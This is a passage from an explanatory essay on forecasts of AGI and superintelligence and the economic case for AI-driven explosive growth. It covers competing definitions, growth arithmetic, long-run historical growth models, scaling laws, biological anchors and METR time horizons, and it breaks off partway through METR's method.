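# Forecasts of the arrival of superintelligence and the economic case for rapid AI-driven progress

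## What is being forecast, and the four claims behind the optimistic case

Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Some forecasters and several heads of AI companies expect one within a few years. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, which is roughly AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work. Many of them also expect superintelligence to make economies grow far faster and people much richer.

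People have made predictions like this for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec said in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has stuck to 2029 since 1999. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites both men's predictions.

As of December 2026, AI is very strong but still uneven. Over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a string of other results. Humans still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). By September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics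 problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that those who had been too optimistic were mostly AI company leaders, and only by a little.

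### Competing definitions

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". In the same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). All three could see the same public results, but Huang and Brockman gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society noted. The institute Legg co-directs has a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and its launch essay lists failures at some basic tasks among the remaining gaps.

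Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, collect eight definitions that forecasters use. Three of them show how far apart the targets can be:

- OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. This is a test of usefulness, and it leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most".
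- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure it with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, on a scale from 0 to 100%. GPT-5 got 57%, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. A system could reach 100% and still cost too much to employ.
- "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often turn this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, so a date for transformative AI is already a forecast about the economy.

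A forecaster who gives 2030 for the first of these and one who gives 2045 for the last may agree about everything.

One person's forecasts can also vary with the definition of AGI. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so his forecast is probably best compared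 with Legg's forecast for full AGI.

Superintelligence also needs a definition, since "much better" is vague. The AI Futures Project defines it as a system that, on almost any cognitive task, exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. Nobody can measure this precisely, but it excludes a system that is only slightly better than the experts.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires economic deployment, but the survey item, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, was about occupations becoming "fully automatable", and a machine that beats people at every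 task would seem to make them so.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that "arrival" can refer to. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then products and workplaces adopt it. Later, its effects show up in productivity and jobs. AI researchers mostly forecast the first event and economists mostly forecast the third, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right.

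### Medians, probabilities and conditions

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He put a 10% chance on a date before mid-2027 and another 10% on a date after 2085.

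Other forecasts fix the date and give a probability. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of still having no AGI in 2050 at 6%. People give noticeably different answers depending on which format a survey uses, even though both describe the same spread of dates and can in principle be converted into each other. A median from one survey and a probability from another may therefore not be comparable.

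Many forecasts also depend on conditions, whether or not these are stated. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes that present trends in investment and scaling will persist. A forecast that holds only if nobody deliberately slows down is conditional. To make it unconditional, the forecaster has to add a judgement about how likely a slowdown is.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows development, a 20% chance if governments or companies do, and a 30% chance that such a slowdown happens. The forecaster's unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. The forecaster could honestly tell one audience 60% and another 48%, because the first figure assumes no slowdown.

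Some forecasts assume that AI companies will not slow down, but they might. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry must slow down. He wanted slower releases of the most advanced models, but not a pause, and Legg called the idea "worth considering", as Constantin reported. If companies do slow down and superintelligence comes late, the delay will not refute forecasts that assumed no slowdown.

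### The four claims

The optimistic case rests on four claims:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. AI will speed up AI research, and so its own development.
3. Output will then grow very fast.
4. People will be better off.

Each claim makes the next more plausible, which is probably why people tend to argue for all four together, but each can be true while the next is false.

Superintelligence could arrive soon even if AI research doesn't speed up much. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among many AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Only the last depends on that feedback loop, so companies might reach superintelligence by buying more chips and relying on human ideas.

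A machine that outdoes every human at nearly everything must also be good at AI research, so it would surely help somewhat with further progress. It is uncertain whether that help would compound, or whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back even a huge supply of artificial researchers. Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the acceleration fades and superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available.

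AI research could also speed up a great deal with little effect on output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the growth economists Jones and Tonetti, models an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because of what they call weak links, tasks that stay slow or scarce and limit total output however fast the other tasks become. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their figures put output about 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model on past automation, though, and an optimist will reply that no earlier machine could take on nearly every task.

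Output could also grow rapidly while most people get poorer. Cunningham (2025) compiles growth forecasts, including one by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AGI adds 18% to growth. In that scenario, wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical threshold, even though everyone still has a job. Whether people are better off then depends on who owns the machines and what governments do with the proceeds.

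### Output, productivity and substitution

Judging the claims about growth and welfare takes a little economics. Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, after removing inflation. A production function is a rule that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. The most common one, named Cobb-Douglas after the two men who introduced it, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

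Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The multiplier A is total factor productivity. It rises when output grows for reasons other than more capital or labour, such as better technology or organisation.

With Cobb-Douglas, percentage gains in the inputs combine with fixed weights:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

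Economists often set α at about one third. If capital then grows by 3% a year, labour by 1% and total factor productivity by 1%, output grows by about 1 + 0.67 + 1, or 2.7%. The weights are constant, so a 3% increase in capital adds about 1% to output however much capital the economy already has.

That is a strong assumption about how well one input can stand in for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of exactly 1. A more general formula allows other values:

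Y = (½ X^ρ + ½ Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Let X be the tasks that AI does and Z the tasks that people do. Start both at 1, keep the human tasks there, and let the AI tasks grow. Total output then rises by these factors:

| Growth in AI tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Million-fold | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million-fold improvement in half the tasks only doubles output, and further improvement adds almost nothing. A similar limit may explain why computers did not transform growth. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year (Jones, cited in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

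The ceiling rises, however, as AI takes over more of the tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a growth model called GATE, which by default sets ρ at −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.6. With that value in the formula above, unlimited AI output in half the tasks would multiply the total by 2.9. If AI did nine tenths of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 35. People who agree that the elasticity is below 1 can therefore still disagree enormously about growth if they disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. GATE produces massive accelerations within five simulated years, including growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely to prove right.

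### The growth arithmetic

If income grows at an annual rate g for 15 years, it multiplies by (1 + g)^15. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%. Rich countries now grow at about 2% a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Income after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
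| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

"Explosive growth" usually means the bottom row. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* gives the standard definition, which is growth at ten times historic rates, or about 30% a year. It calls such growth unprecedented even for poor countries that are catching up quickly. Doubling incomes in 15 years would be a remarkable success for a rich country and would require less than a sixth of that rate.

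AI insiders often cite growth rates from the lower half of the table. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei has suggested 10–15% a year and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% and beyond. The brief covers an essay by the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop reads that as growth of 100% a year, but doublings need not be annual, and two in a decade would require about 15% a year.

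Economists often state their estimates as levels instead, which are hard to compare with growth rates at a glance. For example, if AI makes output 4% higher by 2040, it adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the 14 years from 2026. Cunningham lists an even smaller figure, 0.07%, for the economist Daron Acemoglu, and 18% for Korinek and Suh.

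## The argument from history: AI as the next addition to accumulated tools and institutions

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a well-known historical case for superintelligence in *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay dated 23 September 2024. Altman (2024) argued that people can do far more than their ancestors could because they inherit the tools, knowledge and institutions that earlier generations built, not because their genes have improved. He expected AI to add to this "scaffolding of human progress". He thought it possible that superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days", with "massive prosperity" to follow.

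Counted from the date of the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. About 800 days have passed. Altman gave no probability and said superintelligence might take longer, so his forecast is much less precise than the AI Futures Project's, which gives medians and percentiles.

### The premises

The argument has five steps, and Altman supports some of them much better than others.

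1. People became more capable through inherited tools and institutions. Altman only asserts this, but it is probably right. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time. Cities, writing and metalworking all appeared in the last 10,000 years, so something other than better brains must explain most of the change.
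2. AI will help people solve problems that they could not solve alone. This was a prediction in 2024. In mathematics it has since come true.
3. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, gets predictably better with more computing power and data. Here Altman appeals to evidence, the regularities known as scaling laws, but the essay contains no figures.
4. Superintelligence may therefore be a few thousand days away. He only asserts this. To get a date from a trend, one also has to know how far along the trend superintelligence lies and how fast the resources will grow, and he gives neither.
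5. Prosperity will follow. Altman's support is a comparison: a lamplighter from the past would find today's wealth unimaginable, and people today would feel the same about the world in a hundred years. He adds that without enough computing infrastructure AI would mostly serve the rich.

If AI is one more tool, the past gives little reason to expect a sudden break in growth. Electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet all arrived while income per person in the leading economies grew at a fairly steady rate. Altman lists those four inventions in *Three Observations* (9 February 2025), where he uses AGI to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He calls AGI "just another tool" in one sense, but says that in another sense it's hard not to think "this time it's different".

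The three observations are an attempt to explain the difference:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- The economic value of each further step in intelligence rises "super-exponentially".

The first observation is discouraging if taken alone. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one equal step. Suppose each step triples the value of the system. Spending then rises tenfold for every tripling of value, and investors eventually stop. But if the steps multiply value by 3, then 10, then 30, value soon grows faster than spending. Altman's conclusion that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon depends heavily on the third observation, and he offers no measurement for it. For the second, he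 does report that the price per token (a fragment of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

### What the later essays change

By June 2025, Altman had a better reason to expect a break with the past. In *The Gentle Singularity* he says that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research, and he calls the present situation "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes robots that build more robots, and profits that pay for more data centres. His evidence is thin, since he relies on scientists telling him that AI has made them two or three times more productive. But he correctly predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights.

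The same essay makes prosperity more conditional, saying that abundant intelligence and energy could "theoretically" give people anything else if governance is also good. It calls for researchers to solve alignment first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They think AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. But they say that the good future "will not happen automatically".

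They compare AI to electricity, which they credit with much of the twentieth century's progress. They put the rise in average real income by the end of the century at "about 50% or so", which looks far too low, because income growing at 2% a year more than quadruples in 75 years. But even that is ordinary growth, so electricity is a poor precedent for explosive growth.

In the 2024 version of the argument, AI was mainly a tool that would make people more capable, but by 2026 the argument also included AI as a researcher that could produce the next generation of tools.

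### Why ideas can make growth accelerate

Economists call the design of a tractor non-rival because any number of people can use it at once, unlike a tractor, which can plough only one field at a time. Paul Romer built a theory of growth around this property in 1990. Developing an invention costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population gets more out of each one. A larger population also contains more potential inventors.

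Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses a small example to show how this can speed up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, just as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation, ninefold in the second and would grow 49-fold in the third.

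The acceleration depends on the assumption that output feeds back into technology. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, so growth settles at a constant rate.

For most of history, the feedback worked through population. Ashraf and Galor compared countries and found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology made them more densely populated but had no significant effect on living standards. This is a problem for Altman's last step, because people accumulated tools for thousands of years without getting noticeably richer. The finding also suggests a simple model of growth, which Kremer (1993) set out in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

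Let output be Y = A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land never changes. Population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Putting the two together gives

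growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

where g measures how inventive each person is. When population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. That is much faster than exponential growth, in which the growth rate never changes. In fact the equation sends population to infinity after a number of years equal to 1 divided by the current growth rate. At 2%, that is 50 years.

### Three attempts to fit the long run

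Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. Applying that figure to some of his data shows how well the rule works:

| Year | Population | Actual growth per year afterwards | Growth from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
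| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

This simple rule fits surprisingly well until the last row. Extended from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, it gives an infinite population in about 2026. Kremer did not forecast this, but three engineers led by Heinz von Foerster had done so in 1960, using a similar curve. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. That date passed last month, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

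Kremer's full model allows for the slowdown in population growth. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and above some level of income people have fewer children. The world population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman.

Kremer also used a test that doesn't rely on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them, and they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer puts the probability of getting this order by chance at 1 in 24. The result is suggestive, but four regions are very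 few, and large regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead fits estimates of world output since two million BC with a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In one version, output doubled every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. A smooth curve that reached infinity in 2004 fitted much worse, with an average error of 10% against 1.8%.

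Hanson dates the next jump by assuming that output will double as many times under industry as it did in one of the earlier modes. Depending on the mode, the jump comes in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. After it, output would double every few weeks at the fastest and every four years at the slowest. His preferred version gives a doubling time of about two weeks, but its dates for the jump are 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when he wrote.

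The results also changed considerably between drafts. In June 1998, Hanson gave a doubling time of one month to four years, possibly within 50 years, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In the abstract of another version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century. The qualifier "weakly" is about right because the projection rests on only three or four past growth modes.

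Roodman fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to estimate how growth changes as the economy gets larger, allowing for random shocks such as the Black Death. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that it never does is 1 in 10^69. Neither the range nor the probability allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he adds natural resources that growth can use up, the simulated economy explodes and then collapses.

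The same projection can be checked much sooner. A simpler curve that Roodman fitted to the data shows the world economy growing from about $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. At 3% growth a year, it would reach only about $125 trillion. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gets a median of 2047. He contrasts it with a "reasonable inside view", a forecast from present circumstances, that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

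### Old data and a steady century

These three studies give less independent support than they seem to. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at subsistence income. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people at $400 each. Hanson's series also comes from population estimates. For the last 12,000 years, these are largely the ones Kremer used, from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that some of their early figures had little basis.

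In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to show that growth accelerated continuously, and that the record may reflect a few separate jumps, above all the Industrial Revolution. He also rejected Kremer's rule that growth is proportional to size.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that proportionality is the wrong test. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to a power B. Kremer's rule has B = 1, and ordinary exponential growth has B = 0. Any B above zero still makes growth accelerate and, if the pattern continues, makes the economy reach infinite size in finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time the economy doubles. His mathematics is right, but a single jump in the growth rate around 1800 can also produce a positive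 B, so the estimate doesn't settle whether growth accelerated continuously.

Roodman's own tests support Garfinkel's view here. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and measured how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulated paths, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, the surprises would be scattered at random, but they look more like a sudden jump followed by a plateau.

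The plateau is clearest in the richest countries. Income per person at the economic frontier has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, as Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. These are also the best data available, so an optimist who relies on 10,000 years of poor data has to explain why growth has not accelerated over the past 150 years.

Davidson's explanation is that growth accelerated while richer societies had more people and so more ideas, and stopped accelerating when richer societies began to have fewer children. This is plausible and fits both trends, but so does Hanson's account, since growth within a mode is steady. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out that a history of separate modes still raises the question of whether a faster one could follow. However, such a history can't supply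 a reliable date.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Even steady growth has needed more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. They found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

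Altman's essays leave this out. If each new part of the scaffolding costs more than the last, a growing stock of tools doesn't by itself produce faster growth. Jones had already proposed an equation that captures the problem:

growth rate of A = g × (number of researchers) / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, a larger stock of technology makes each further percentage gain harder, so growth stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Kremer ruled out φ above 1, which would let technology accelerate without more people. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. With φ above 1, it should have risen by even more in the twentieth century, but it did not.

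Progress can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find. Ideas were presumably getting harder to find in earlier centuries too, but population rose fast enough to make up for it. In the chip figures, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings of chip power, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers who could run on those chips, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed. This assumes that AI can do the whole job, including any parts that depend on slow factories and experiments.

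### Institutions are also part of the scaffolding

Altman counts "the infrastructure of society" as part of what people inherit. AI clearly adds tools to that inheritance, but it is much less clear that it adds courts, property rights, universities or trustworthy governments.

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), described institutions as the rules of the game in a society, which determine which activities pay. If the rules reward piracy, for example, people invest in becoming better pirates. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), argued that the Industrial Revolution had partly cultural origins in early modern Europe, which had a competitive market for ideas and a community of scholars who shared their findings across borders. Europe industrialised before China, even though China had printing, gunpowder and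 the compass first. Both historians held that tools produce lasting growth only where institutions and culture encourage people to use and improve them.

Kremer's paper illustrates the same point with Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and had not invented much of the technology it used. Belgium was rich because it had the skills and institutions to use what others invented. Societies can also lose what they have accumulated. Tasmanians, for example, once made bone tools but later lost the ability.

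This undermines the inference from "people accumulated tools and institutions" to "AI will bring prosperity". If AI greatly improves tools but institutions stay the same, people will get better at whatever the existing rules reward, which could be research or fraud. Altman and Pachocki seem to accept this by 2026. They compare AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests, and they call for an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary. OpenAI has a team working on how to restructure a free society around AI, a question that Ball (2026) describes as open in *Introducing Intelligence Age*.

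An optimist can fairly reply that rich countries already have institutions that support growth, and that AI only has to work within them. This is a good reason to expect growth to continue, but a weaker one to expect 30% a year, because no society has ever run its courts, schools and elections while its economy doubled every two and a half years.

### AI in place of population growth

The best version of the historical argument relies on a feedback loop between output, population and ideas, rather than on a comparison with earlier tools. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. By about 1900, however, people in the richer countries had begun to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people there. If AI systems can do research, more output could again lead to more researchers, because it could pay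 for the chips and electricity to run them. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

Electricity and the internet didn't speed up growth the way Altman's comparison might suggest, because they helped researchers but did not replace them. The number of researchers still depended on births and education. Replacing researchers with AI also removes a delay, since a child takes more than 20 years to become a scientist, while a company can start another copy of a trained model as soon as it has the hardware.

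But the replacement has to be nearly complete, since any research tasks left to people would become weak links. Besides inventing, the people in Kremer's model also farmed, built, traded and bought the results, and an AI that only does research leaves those activities to the existing population.

Nobody can predict from ancient growth rates when the new loop might start. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve in which the number of inventors rose with output, a relationship that ended long before anyone built an AI that could do research. Altman's "few thousand days" is unrelated to that curve. The loop's start date depends on how fast AI systems are improving and how many of them companies can afford to run.

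## Extrapolating computing power and AI performance

To get a date for AGI or superintelligence, forecasters most often extend a trend. They measure something that has grown steadily, such as the computing power that goes into training AI models. They choose a threshold, a level of that quantity that stands for the ability they want to forecast. Then they extend the line and see when it crosses the threshold. If the quantity doubles every d months, the wait is

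months = d × log₂(threshold / present level)

People who use this method mostly disagree about where to put the threshold and whether the trend will continue.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is a natural thing to extrapolate because models improve so predictably with it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed this for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text:

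loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is a floor, an estimate of how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
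| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the error that training can remove. Altman's first observation, that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, is a loose version of this. But the formula predicts only loss, and nobody can tell from a model's loss, such as 1.75, whether it could run a laboratory.

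Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. Better algorithms add to this. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and estimated a gain of about 3.5 times a year.

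Multiplying 5 by 3 implies that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The two low estimates together give 7-fold growth, and the two high ones give 32-fold. This assumes that hardware and software progress are independent, which is doubtful. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain from algorithms appears only at large scale, so slower growth in compute would probably slow the gains from algorithms too.

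### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing it with several biological processes.

- A human lifetime gives the lowest figure. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is 10^24.
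- Evolution gives the highest. Cotra put the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10^41.
- In between, she imagined a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used scaling laws to work out its training needs. The answer depends heavily on how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well, which could be seconds or years.

The lowest and highest of these thresholds are 17 powers of ten apart. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would take more than 14 years to get from one to the other, so the choice of anchor matters at least as much as the trend. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, with most of the remaining weight on anchors between them. After adding assumptions about chip prices, algorithms and spending, she got a median forecast of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about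 2040.

Companies have since passed the lowest threshold. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 500 times the raw lifetime figure, and it did not transform the economy. Cotra's largest error was probably to assume that algorithmic progress would halve compute requirements only every two to three years. Over six years, halving every two and a half years gives a fivefold gain, while halving every eight months gives about a 500-fold gain. Correcting this makes her dates considerably earlier.

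Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is weak evidence of how much a completely different design would need. Moravec used the same kind of comparison to arrive at his missed date of 2010, which gives the objection some support.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner based his threshold on earlier AI models instead. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. GPT-4 had roughly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than GPT-2. He expected chips and algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year, for another three to six by the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or giving models tools, memory and time to reason.

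He argued that if a similar increase produced a similar jump, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Those models would then speed up research and could reach superintelligence by the end of the decade.

He was right about the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, somewhat faster than his figure. He expected a one-gigawatt computing cluster around 2026, and the largest data centres are now approaching that. The first reasoning models, a clear case of unhobbling, appeared three months after his essay.

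His 2027 deadline has not passed, but it looks hard to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The school-age comparison is the weakest step in his argument. GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any high-school student but failed at things a child can do, so it's hard to say what "the same jump again" would be.

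### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI ability in hours of human work, which avoids the comparison with schoolchildren. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure that METR used until this autumn:

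1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
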